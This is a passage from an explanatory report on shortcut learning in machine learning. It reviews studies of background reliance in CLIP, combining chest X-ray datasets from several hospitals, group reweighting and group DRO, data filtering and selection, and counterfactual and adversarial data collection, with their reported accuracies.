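Agarwal and colleagues then ran a more controlled test by editing 1,650 ImageNet pictures to show each object in 20 settings. For ViT-L/14, backgrounds accounted for 17.1% of the errors after training on OpenAI's 400 million pictures, 16.9% after training on LAION-2B, and 15.7% after training on either DataComp-1B or DFN-2B. They conclude that well-chosen data reduces reliance on backgrounds and that size alone does not. The differences are small, though, and the pattern was reversed for a smaller network, ViT-B/32, where backgrounds accounted for 23.6% of the errors after training on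 DataComp-1B and 14.0% after training on OpenAI's data.

CLIP does better in other comparisons. *From What to How* (2025) found it more robust to spurious features than simple linear classifiers, and larger CLIP models more robust than smaller ones. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds, where it recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% of those on land. Its worst-group accuracy was higher than the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues got from ordinary training on Waterbirds itself. But the background still affected CLIP, and more than it affected CLIPpy, a model with a different design that had trained on only 12 million pictures.

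### Adding a second hospital

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested whether adding a second source of training data can harm a model's performance. They used four public collections of chest X-rays, treating each as one hospital: MIMIC (243,000 images), CheXpert (192,000), NIH (113,000) and PadChest (100,000). The nine labels were seven diseases, the presence of any of them, and "no finding". For each label, they trained one network on a single hospital's images and another on the same images plus those of a second hospital. This gave 108 comparisons, each repeated with three random seeds.

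The researchers tested both networks on the same new X-rays from the two hospitals, divided the patients into four groups by hospital and label, and compared worst-group accuracy. This set-up favours the larger training set, because the added images come from one of the hospitals in the test. Even so, adding the second hospital's images lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons, or 43%. When the researchers kept the training set at its original size by replacing some of the first hospital's images with the second's, the share rose to 51%. The larger number of images therefore helped, but often not enough to prevent a drop in worst-group accuracy.

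As in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, the proposed cause is that disease rates differ between the collections:

| Label | MIMIC | CheXpert | NIH | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 6.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Enlarged heart | 17.1% | 12.4% | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 11.8% | 26.0% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 4.2% | 9.3% | 4.7% | 0.3% |

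Suppose a developer combines CheXpert and PadChest to train a network to detect edema. CheXpert supplies two thirds of all the images but 98% of those with edema (about 49,900, compared with about 1,200 from PadChest). The network can therefore lower its average loss by treating the same faint shadow as edema in a CheXpert image and as harmless in a PadChest image. PadChest patients with edema are most at risk from this.

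A simple classifier could identify the hospital almost perfectly from the internal features of every disease network, even for hospitals absent from that network's training data. Networks trained to identify the hospital were right 73% of the time when given only a central patch of 8 by 8 pixels, compared with 25% for guessing among the four hospitals.

To check whether the disease networks used this information, Compton and colleagues separated the images that the hospital shortcut would label correctly from those it would mislabel. In 37 of the 47 comparisons where worst-group accuracy fell, adding the second hospital's data raised accuracy on the images the shortcut would label correctly and lowered it on the others. In 44 of the 47, the worst group was one the shortcut would mislabel.

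A change in the overall disease rate may also have contributed. Adding a hospital with few cases makes the disease rarer in the training data, which could make a network less likely to report it at any hospital. Many of the networks already missed most sick patients, with a median worst-group accuracy of only 16% for pneumonia and 36% for an enlarged heart. For most diseases, adding the second hospital's data did more harm when its disease rate was lower relative to the first hospital's, which both explanations predict.

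The harm also depended on the disease. Additional data almost always helped with enlarged hearts but usually hurt with pneumonia, although the rates of both differ widely between hospitals. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so a network relies less on the hospital as a clue. They acknowledge other possible causes, such as differences in how the hospitals assigned the labels.

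They then tried balancing the datasets by discarding images without the disease from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the two rates matched. For edema at CheXpert and PadChest, this would mean keeping all 1,200 or so PadChest images with edema but only about 3,500 of the nearly 99,000 without it. Doing so would remove the correlation between hospital and edema, but would also discard 95% of the PadChest data.

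In 47 comparisons, adding the second hospital's data had lowered worst-group accuracy. Balancing raised it in 45 of these, but the balanced combination beat training on the first hospital alone in only 33. Balancing lowered worst-group accuracy in 26 of the other 61 comparisons, where the second hospital's data had already helped. The loss of data was probably the main reason, because balancing did harm less often when the researchers kept the size of the training set fixed. For a given disease, balancing helped most where the two hospitals' rates differed most.

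This balancing also makes the disease more common in the combined data, so part of its benefit may come from the higher disease rate rather than from removing the hospital shortcut. Discarding images at random until the overall disease rate matched that of the balanced data, without equalising the hospitals, would help separate the two effects.

Even without a loss of data, equal disease rates do not guarantee that a network will ignore the hospital. Suppose a disease makes the lungs look whiter, and one hospital's scanner makes every image whiter. A network detects the disease more accurately if it uses signs of the hospital to correct for the scanner, even though hospital and disease are unrelated in the balanced data. That correction may be wrong at a third hospital. Compton and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that balancing can fail in this way when the image does not reveal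 the hospital with certainty. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and the networks for that disease also carried the least information about the hospital. This supports the theory only weakly, because it is a result for one disease.

The experiments covered one network design and never combined data from more than two hospitals. The researchers also decided when to stop training using a measure that ignored which hospital each image came from. Using worst-group accuracy instead might have made the combined data more useful. They balanced the data only by discarding images, not by reweighting them.

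### When more data helps

Some researchers have varied the diversity of a dataset without changing its size. In work reported by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences in 2022, Xavier Boix and colleagues built datasets with equal numbers of pictures, some showing objects mostly from one viewpoint and others from many. Networks trained on more viewpoints were better at recognising objects from viewpoints they had not seen for those objects, but as they improved on these new combinations, they got worse at familiar ones. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024), a controlled study, found that more variety within each category improved CLIP's robustness, whereas extreme imbalance in category frequency made the models more biased.

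Diversity can also require longer training. *Facts in Stats* (2025) trained language models on artificial sequences that placed facts in different templates, then tested recall of the facts in templates where they had not appeared. Training on too few templates could severely reduce recall. Recall was best with many templates if training was long enough, but with an intermediate number if training was short. At every level of diversity, the network had parameter settings that would have solved the test perfectly, but training on uniform data did not reliably reach them.

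A larger dataset is most likely to help when it adds conditions that the old one lacked, as the web collections did by including drawings. More examples from the same sources can also help if those sources already contain evidence against the shortcut. In the sample-size formula of Zhou and colleagues, for instance, extra examples help only when the environments differ.

More data does little against a shortcut if the shortcut predicts the label as often in the new examples as in the old ones, and the network can already fit the data by using the shortcut and memorising a few exceptions. Accuracy may still rise, which can hide the lack of progress. In that case, the strength of the correlation between the shortcut and the label matters more than the number of examples. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) varied that strength in a set of handwritten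 digits. Methods designed to suppress the shortcut did not substantially outperform ordinary training until the spurious feature appeared with one label more than 85% of the time. At 95%, most of them improved the AUC by about 5 to 10 points.

More data does harm when it introduces a correlation that outweighs the value of the extra examples. Adding data from a second hospital can introduce one if the two hospitals' disease rates differ. A larger collection can introduce one less visibly, as in the larger ImageNet, where compression and category are more strongly linked. Before combining two sources, developers can compare how common each label is in both and test whether a classifier can tell the sources apart. If the rates differ and the classifier succeeds, developers can measure accuracy for each label at each source, which can reveal damage that average accuracy on the combined data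 will not.

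## Trials of removing and reweighting examples

Dataset makers who find a shortcut can sometimes remove examples or give some more weight in training instead of collecting new ones. Which methods they can use depends on what they know about the groups in the data. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts methods by whether they need group labels for the training set, only for the validation set, or not at all.

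### Cutting and reweighting labelled groups

The simplest repair is to cut every group at random to the size of the smallest. Reweighting keeps every example but draws from each group equally often during training, so examples from small groups count for more. On Waterbirds, the two methods have these effects:

| Group | Pictures | Left after cutting | Weight of each picture after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
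| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 56 | 1 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 56 | 3.3 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 56 | 19 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 56 | 62 |

Cutting leaves 224 of the 4,795 pictures, or 4.7%. Most of the discarded pictures are landbirds on land, but the cut also removes 128 of the 184 landbirds on water, which are counterexamples. A milder cut would equalise the number of pictures on each background within each kind of bird. That would leave 480 pictures, including all 240 counterexamples, and the background would still carry no information about the label.

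Removing examples works well despite the loss of data. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared seven methods on four datasets in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. For each method, they tried 50 combinations of settings and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 89.1% after removing examples, 87.6% after reweighting them and 85.5% after ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues had first measured 60.0% for ordinary training, so the choice of settings seems to matter more here than removing or reweighting examples.

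Reweighting depends heavily on *regularisation*, which means keeping a network from fitting its training data perfectly, for instance by penalising large parameter values or stopping training early. The maximum-margin result of Soudry and colleagues suggests why. In a linear model that can classify every training example correctly, giving some examples more weight does not change the solution that training approaches, but removing examples can. Idrissi and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. When they allowed only weak regularisation, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points on average if they reweighted examples, but by only 1.5 points if they removed them.

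Stopping early also makes reweighting more like removing examples. Training of the best reweighted network for CelebA stopped after about three passes, when it had used all the rare photographs many times but only 44% of the common ones.

### Training on the worst group's loss

Reweighting fixes the weights in advance from the size of each group. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts them during training according to how badly the network is doing on each group. Its goal is the setting w that makes the highest group loss as low as possible:

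minimise over w: max over groups g of E_g(w)

Here E_g(w) is the average loss in group g. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues gives each group a weight q_g. When it processes an example from a group, it multiplies that group's weight by exp(η × loss), then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. The constant η sets how fast the weights change. Suppose four groups start with equal weights, one has a loss of 1.5, the others have a loss of 0.1, and η is 0.1. If the algorithm updates every group at each step and the losses stay the same, the weight of the high-loss group rises from 25% to 28% after one step and 57% after ten.

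Sagawa and colleagues published these results in 2019, with worst-group accuracy first and average accuracy second:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% / 97.0% | 88.0% / 95.1% | 91.4% / 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% / 94.9% | 83.3% / 92.9% | 88.9% / 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% / 82.8% | 64.8% / 81.2% | 77.7% / 81.4% |

Group DRO also needs strong regularisation. A network that has memorised its training set has almost no loss in any group, so the algorithm has nothing left to correct. On CelebA with standard settings, both group DRO and ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%.

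When a group has only 56 pictures, a low training loss on it is weak evidence that the model will do well on new pictures of the same kind. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant chosen by trial. On Waterbirds, with a strong penalty on large weights, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

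Group labels can still help when they are somewhat inaccurate. On CelebA, the researchers replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which gave 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ordinary training with the same penalty.

In the 2021 comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, group DRO had the highest worst-group accuracy on average over the four datasets, at 80.5%, with cutting next at 78.8%. Group DRO led only because of MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% and cutting scored 68.9%. Cutting averaged slightly higher on the other three datasets. Only about 7% of MultiNLI's training examples contain one of the negation words that define its groups, yet cutting discards 96% of the data to balance them.

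### Retraining only the last layer

A neural network turns a picture into a list of numbers, its features, and its last layer combines them into an answer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed leaving the features alone. Their method, deep feature reweighting, has two steps:

1. Train a network on all the data in the ordinary way, without group labels.
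2. Discard its last layer and train a new one on a much smaller set in which every group is equally common.

According to *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), the key hypothesis is that ordinary training learns the core features, but the last layer gives the spurious ones too much weight. The results on Waterbirds support this. Deep feature reweighting reached 92.1% accuracy in the worst group and 96.7% on average, so it lowered average accuracy less than group DRO had.

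Part of the gain may come from additional counterexamples, because the small balanced set usually comes from the validation set. In Waterbirds, the validation set is a quarter the size of the training set, but half of its waterbirds are on land, so it has more than twice as many pictures of waterbirds on land as the training set does. A validation set split off at random from the training data would offer no such advantage.

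The method cannot recover a core feature that the network never learned. It also has difficulty when one number in the list responds to both the bird and the background, because the last layer can only change that number's weight. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) examined individual features in networks trained on Waterbirds and on photographs of skin lesions. It concluded that retraining can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves the network susceptible to spurious correlations.

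### Dropping the examples that simple classifiers get right

When nobody has labelled the groups, a program can look for suspiciously easy examples. *WinoGrande* introduced AFLite, a form of adversarial filtering, along with its benchmark. It fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 of its 53,000 questions, used the model to turn the other 47,000 into lists of numbers, and discarded the 6,000. AFLite then trains simple linear classifiers on random parts of the remaining data and has them predict the labels of the rest. Each example's score is the share of its predicted labels that are correct, and the filter drops examples with high scores.

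*Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023), a study of how language models order events in time, used 20 classifiers and dropped every example with a score above 0.8. Applied once to the cow and camel photographs, such a rule could drop most of the 950 typical photographs, because classifiers that had picked up the background would label them correctly. The 50 counterexamples would remain, and sand would now indicate a cow. The original algorithm reduces this risk by dropping a limited number of examples, training new classifiers on the rest and repeating, so the background becomes less useful as the data approach balance.

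AFLite needs no list of spurious features, and *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) reports that it removes examples with previously unknown ones. But it assumes that easy examples are easy because of a shortcut. A cow in clear profile is also easy, so the filter may drop it. The filter also tends to keep mislabeled examples, because the classifiers' predictions don't match the wrong labels. After filtering, accuracy on SNLI fell from 92% to 62%. Removing shortcuts could explain that drop, but so could keeping the examples that are hard for legitimate reasons.

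### Finding counterexamples through training errors

Networks tend to learn the spurious feature first, so their early mistakes can reveal the counterexamples. Just Train Twice, a method from 2021, trains a network briefly and records the training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a new network on the same data with those examples repeated, typically 4 to 100 times.

Training of the first network has to stop at the right moment. If it goes on too long, the network memorises the counterexamples and makes no errors on them. If it stops too early, many of the network's errors are unrelated to the spurious feature.

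In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, Just Train Twice was about as accurate as ordinary training in the worst group on Waterbirds (85.6% against 85.5%) and less accurate on CelebA (75.6% against 79.7%). It helped on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, raising worst-group accuracy from 61.3% to 67.8%. Its average over all four datasets was 74.1%, compared with 76.2% for reweighting examples so that each class counted equally, which also requires no group labels.

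Mislabelled examples are a particular danger, because even a network that has learned a good rule will disagree with their labels. If 1% of the labels in Waterbirds were incorrect, about 48 pictures would be mislabelled, compared with 240 counterexamples. With a stronger correlation, the mislabelled pictures can outnumber the counterexamples. One version of the coloured digits has 257 counterexamples among 52,808 pictures, so a 1% error rate would mean 528 mislabelled pictures. Repeating those 100 times would teach the network the wrong labels.

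Error-based methods also rely on counterexamples in the training data. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) tested Learning from Failure, which trains a second network mainly on examples that were hard for a first. On the standard Waterbirds dataset, its worst-group accuracy was 79.1%, compared with 64.9% for ordinary training. When every training picture had the usual background for its bird, the figures fell to 61.5% and 46.4%. The method still helped, perhaps because the hardest pictures were those with the least typical backgrounds, but it did not make up for the missing counterexamples.

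Methods that train without group labels usually still need them to choose settings. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. With settings chosen using group labels, the best and worst of the seven methods had differed by only 11 points.

### Selecting small training subsets

Developers often train on a small subset of a dataset to save computation, and how they choose it can accidentally strengthen or weaken a shortcut. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) used ten datasets to test five scores for ranking examples and five rules for choosing from the ranked examples.

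One of the scores, EL2N, measures the distance between a network's predicted probabilities and the correct label. With two labels, it is √2 times the probability given to the wrong one. A picture scores 0.14 if the network gives the wrong label a 10% chance, and 1.27 if the chance is 90%. Counterexamples therefore tend to get high scores.

Dharmasiri and colleagues measured the remaining correlation with the *bias level*, the highest value of P(a | y)/P(a) for any label y and spurious feature a. Since they made the labels equally common, a Waterbirds subset with the original correlation has a bias level of about 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The bias level would be 2 for a perfect correlation and 1 for none. On a dataset of city and country cars with a misleading object nearby, the 10% of pictures with the highest EL2N scores had a bias level of 1.54, and a random 10% had 1.92. The 10% with the lowest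 scores, which are the easiest pictures, had a bias level of 2.0 because they included practically no counterexamples.

A lower bias level did not reliably lead to better worst-group accuracy. These are five of the results for subsets with 40% of the data:

| Dataset | Random | Hardest | Easiest | Balanced with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 62.0% | 87.2% | 0.0% | 84.4% |
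| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% | 83.3% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 73.8% | 78.5% | 58.6% | 78.5% |
| MultiNLI | 60.5% | 46.0% | 46.0% | 57.6% |
| CelebA | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% | 71.1% |

Choosing the hardest examples did better than choosing at random on six of the ten datasets, equally well on one and worse on three. On CelebA, choosing the easiest photographs gave the best result, possibly because hair colour is often ambiguous and many of the hardest photographs have doubtful labels.

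Models trained on very small subsets of hard examples performed badly, both on average and in the worst group. The correlation between shortcut and label did not explain this, because when the researchers fixed the number of examples from each group, choosing the hardest ones within each group still gave worst-group accuracy no better than choosing at random, and sometimes lower. Leaving out the hardest 3% of the data, which are likely to include wrong labels and outliers, improved results for subsets containing 2% or 5% of Waterbirds.

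Scores that measure how unusual a picture looks to a pretrained network changed the bias level much less. They are safer for a developer who only wants a smaller dataset, but they do little to remove a shortcut.

### Separating a hard background from a hard bird

EL2N gives each picture a single score, so a common landbird on water can look as difficult as a rare bird on its usual background. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (June 2026), Fazla and Hashemi tried to separate these two kinds of difficulty. They started from the *memorisation score*, which is the probability that a network labels an example correctly after training on it, minus the same probability when the example is left out. Counterexamples and rare birds both tend to score high. Measuring the score would mean retraining the network for every example, so they used each example's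 average loss during training instead.

Their method works as follows:

1. A first network trains for a tenth of the usual time. After each pass, the examples with the lowest loss gain weight, which pushes the network further towards the spurious feature.
2. A second network trains with the first one's predictions added to its own. It gains little by learning what the first already supplies, so it has to learn other features.
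3. The method divides the examples into two clusters by their loss in the first network and keeps the high-loss cluster, which should contain the counterexamples.
4. It fills the remaining places from the other cluster, using the second network's losses to judge how difficult the core feature is. Small subsets get a spread of difficulties, and larger ones get the easiest examples.

An ordinary network then trains on the chosen subset. On Waterbirds, the results were as follows, with worst-group accuracy first and average accuracy second:

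| Share of the data | Two-network selection | Highest EL2N scores | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.9% / 92.8% | 88.1% / 89.5% | 62.2% / 96.7% |
| 20% | 90.6% / 96.7% | 89.6% / 98.1% | 73.4% / 97.2% |
| 40% | 88.6% / 92.6% | 85.3% / 98.4% | 75.5% / 97.4% |
| 80% | 83.7% / 96.9% | 81.1% / 98.1% | 79.4% / 97.8% |
| 100% | 81.2% / 98.0% | 81.2% / 98.0% | 81.2% / 98.0% |

Adding randomly chosen data helped the worst group, but adding data to a well-chosen subset mostly harmed that group. The 10% subset has about 480 pictures, and the dataset contains 240 counterexamples, so a subset of this size can be almost perfectly balanced. Any further pictures have to come from the majority, which restores some of the correlation. A developer without group labels would not know how many counterexamples there are, and so would not know that 10% was a good choice.

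The simpler EL2N score also did well on Waterbirds, but the new method works on more datasets. With 20% of the Waterbirds data, EL2N came within about a point of the new method's worst-group accuracy and had higher average accuracy. With 20% of the coloured digits, the new method scored 85.3% in the worst group, compared with 49.7% for EL2N.

### How the methods now compare

Fazla and Hashemi copied most of the competing scores for Waterbirds from earlier papers, which makes that comparison unreliable. Training details alone can change a result by more than ten points. For example, the hardest 40% of Waterbirds by EL2N gave a worst-group accuracy of 74.6% in the study by Dharmasiri and colleagues and 85.3% in theirs. On two other datasets, they ran every method themselves. MetaShift has cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, and UrbanCars-B has city and country cars on matching or mismatched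 backgrounds:

| Method | Group labels needed | MetaShift, worst / average | UrbanCars-B, worst / average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, labels balanced | None | 73.2% / 87.3% | 66.0% / 83.3% |
| Reweighting groups | Training and validation | 75.7% / 88.5% | 74.5% / 87.2% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 74.1% / 87.6% | 71.3% / 85.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 75.2% / 95.2% | 77.5% / 81.0% |
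| Two-network selection, 10% of data | None | 79.4% / 85.0% | 84.3% / 86.9% |

The new method leads clearly on UrbanCars-B. Its lead on MetaShift is less secure, because its worst-group accuracy there changed from 76.9% with 20% of the data to 82.6% with 40%. Group DRO, the strongest method in 2019, did slightly worse than plain reweighting on both datasets. Fazla and Hashemi used no group labels, but they took their training settings from earlier studies, which had probably used such labels to tune them.

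Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested methods under harsher conditions, with little data, a very strong spurious correlation and a validation set with the same correlation. Group DRO and last-layer retraining generally did worse than methods that use heat maps or similar explanations to find and suppress the spurious feature. The most consistent method, which Bender had helped to develop, adds altered examples to the training data.

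The skewed validation set made it hard to choose settings for any method. For example, a validation set made from a random fifth of the skewed Waterbirds data would have contained about 14 waterbirds on land, so a single picture would have changed the measured accuracy for that group by 7 points. Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain group labels automatically by clustering heat maps with Spectral Relevance Analysis, but this worked poorly for complex features and very small groups.

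### DataComp and the filtering of web data

Nobody can label the groups in billions of web pictures, so curators rely on general quality filters. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues created DataComp in 2023 to compare such filters. Unlike most machine-learning competitions, it fixes the model and lets entrants change the dataset. In its main track, entrants receive a pool of captioned pictures from Common Crawl, up to 12.8 billion pairs at the largest of four scales, and decide which to keep. Everyone at a given scale then trains the same CLIP model with the same settings on the same total number of examples, repeating smaller selections more often. Differences in the results therefore come from the choice of data and not from extra computation.

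The score is the model's average over 38 tests, without further training on any of them. They include ImageNet, several out-of-distribution versions of it such as ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, and more specialised tasks such as classifying satellite images. A better filter can raise this average in many ways, for instance by removing examples whose captions do not describe their pictures, so a higher score does not show that a model relies less on any particular shortcut.

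The organisers' best filter kept a pair if the picture resembled those in ImageNet and an existing CLIP model scored the caption as a match for the picture. The resulting dataset, DataComp-1B, has about 1.4 billion pairs. A model trained on it scored 79.2% on ImageNet, 3.7 points more than OpenAI's CLIP of the same design after the same amount of training.

Direct evidence on shortcuts is mixed. Models trained on DataComp-1B lost much less accuracy than models trained on LAION-2B when Wang and colleagues tested them on images with unusual backgrounds, but the two datasets differed little when Agarwal and colleagues isolated the effect of backgrounds. These results do not establish that quality filters reduce reliance on backgrounds.

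Filtering by CLIP matching score could increase shortcut learning. A CLIP model that partly relies on grass to recognise cows may give a lower score to a correctly captioned picture of a cow on a beach, making the filter more likely to discard it. Selecting the easiest examples did similar harm on Waterbirds. Curators could check for this effect by counting how often common animals appear on unusual backgrounds before and after filtering.

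## Trials of adding examples

Removing or reweighting examples only changes the proportions of what a dataset already contains. If all 500 cows in a dataset stood on grass and all 500 camels stood on sand, every subset and every weighting would still pair each animal with the same background. Adding photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass would break that pairing without discarding any data.

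It is hard to know which examples to add. Collecting more photos of cows will mostly yield more cows in meadows, so someone must first suspect that the model relies on the background. Similarly, Murray and colleagues could add true claims about inventions to Tülu 3's training data only because they had already traced its wrongful denials to a set of rejections. Some methods need less specific knowledge. For example, a person who knows what makes a review favourable can rewrite it as an unfavourable one without knowing which irrelevant words tend to appear in either kind.

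### A second picture for every question

VQA is a dataset of 614,000 questions about 204,000 photographs, and many of the answers are easy to guess without looking at the photograph. "Tennis" was right for 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "yes" was right for 87% of those that began "Do you see a". The question writers could see the photographs, so they asked about a clock tower, for example, only when the photograph showed one.

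Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, tried to give every question a second picture with a different answer. They showed workers the question, its answer and the 24 pictures most similar to the original picture. A worker picked one for which the question still made sense but the answer changed, and ten other people then answered the question for the new picture.

For a yes/no question, such a pair balances every word and every combination of words in the question. Schwartz and Stanovsky classify the method as dataset balancing. They warn that too much balance leaves nothing to learn, but this doesn't apply to these pairs because the picture still determines the answer.

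The table compares a model that saw only the question with the winner of a 2016 competition on VQA, which also saw the picture:

| Training set | Test set | Question only | Question and picture | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 48.2% | 60.4% | 12.2 |
| Original | Balanced | 41.4% | 54.2% | 12.8 |
| Balanced, original size | Balanced | 41.5% | 56.1% | 14.6 |
| Balanced, about twice the size | Balanced | 43.0% | 59.1% | 16.1 |

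Both models lost six to seven points on the balanced test, which suggests that the better one also relied on clues in the questions. Training on balanced data of the same size recovered only 1.9 points. Doubling the balanced data added another 3.1 points, so the extra examples helped more than balancing did.

Workers found no suitable second picture for 22% of the questions. Often the object was too small to appear in similar photographs, or the alternative answer was rare, as with a banana that isn't yellow. The method therefore leaves some of the strongest correlations in place. For about 9% of the questions, the new picture turned out to have the same answer as the old one.

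### Editing a text until its label changes

Text is easier to alter than a photograph. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid workers 65 cents per review to rewrite film reviews so that negative ones became positive and vice versa. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes.

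One negative review complained of "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave a score of 3 out of 10. The editor replaced "worst" with "wildest" and the 3 with an 8. The pair has these effects:

| Feature | Original (negative) | Edited (positive) | Link with the label in this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sports" | Present | Present | None |
| "worst" | Present | Absent | Goes with negative |
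| "wildest" | Absent | Present | Goes with positive |
| Score | 3 | 8 | Higher goes with positive |

In the pair, "sports" appears equally often under both labels, and the editor didn't need to know that the word was a clue to achieve this. But the score still predicts the label perfectly, so a classifier could learn to rely on it and ignore the prose. That classifier would fail on reviews without a score.

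The same arithmetic applies to a whole dataset. Suppose 1,000 reviews mention "horror" and 700 of them are negative. If workers edit all 1,000, they add 700 positive reviews and 300 negative ones, so each label has 1,000 reviews and the correlation disappears. If they edit only a random 9%, the negative share falls from 70% to about 67%.

Kaushik and colleagues compared training on 3,400 original reviews with training on 1,700 originals and their 1,700 edited versions. They tested a simple linear classifier and BERT:

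| Test reviews | Linear, originals only | Linear, with edits | BERT, originals only | BERT, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 85.1% | 83.7% | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Edited film reviews | 54.3% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon products | 74.7% | 77.1% | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Yelp | 81.8% | 87.6% | 85.3% | 89.4% |

The large gains on edited reviews are weak evidence of better understanding, because the same workers' habits shaped both the training and the test edits. BERT distinguished edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. The gains on Amazon and Yelp reviews are more convincing, since nobody had edited those.

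The researchers also had workers edit SNLI's sentence pairs. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 69.0% on the ordinary test, but 15.4% on pairs whose premise workers had rewritten to change the label. When trained only on edited pairs, such a classifier did no better than always choosing the most common label.

### Why the gains from editing were uneven

Later studies found smaller benefits from edited data, or none. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, traced part of the problem to core features that the editors left unchanged. One reviewer, for example, wrote that a film had hardly any action but called the ending "still shocking". An editor made the review negative by adding that there was hardly any reason to keep watching. The praise for the ending appears under both labels, so it looks as irrelevant to the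 label as the film's genre.

Joshi and He showed mathematically, in a linear model, that editing examples to flip their labels can teach a model to ignore core features the edits leave unchanged. Suppose a core feature averages +0.5 in positive examples and −0.5 in negative ones. If an editor flips the labels by changing something else, the edited negatives average +0.5 and the edited positives −0.5. In the combined data, the feature then averages zero under both labels, as an unedited spurious feature does, and the model learns to ignore both. If the edits cover too little of the core signal, the model has a larger error than it would without them.

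To test this on real text, they sorted the SNLI edits by type and fine-tuned RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 1,400 examples, half of them originals and half edits. The comparison set had 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples:

| Training set | Test: replaced words | Test: insertions | Test: changed numbers | Test: negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
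| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on replaced words or on insertions improved accuracy on edits of the same type but reduced it on most others. Training on replaced phrases, the broadest type, gave mixed results, and on a test of replaced phrases it did slightly worse than training on ordinary examples (75.3% against 76.8%). Mixing more types of edit without increasing the number of examples raised accuracy on MNLI. Collecting more edits of the same types was less useful. Edited data gave higher accuracy on MNLI than ordinary SNLI data only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. RoBERTa eventually did better when trained on ordinary data (73.8% against 70.0%).

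Editing also made some known shortcuts worse. Hypotheses with negation words were contradictions even more often in the edited data than in the original examples. On MNLI examples where relying on a negation word gives the wrong label, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited data and 63.3% after training on ordinary data. Editing only the premise avoids this problem because the hypothesis stays the same.

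Language models can now write such edits. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes a method that finds telltale phrases in hypotheses, then uses a language model to change the subject, action or setting of the premise so that the same phrase appears with two different labels. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) allowed more than minimal changes to film reviews. In some settings, their machine-written examples produced better sentiment classifiers than human edits, which fits Joshi and He's argument for variety.

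### Writing examples to fool a model

In *adversarial data collection*, dataset makers ask people to find examples that a current model gets wrong, instead of naming a spurious feature. For *Adversarial NLI*, writers had up to five attempts per passage to fool the model in the first round and ten in later rounds, and other workers checked the labels. After training on the second round's examples, RoBERTa's accuracy on that round's test rose from 19.3% to 44.3%, but its accuracy on MNLI hardly changed. The starting score was low partly because the test was built from examples that had fooled similar models.

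In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write either ordinary questions about Wikipedia passages or questions meant to fool one of two language models. All workers earned 75 cents for five questions, and those trying to fool a model earned another 15 cents for each question that succeeded.

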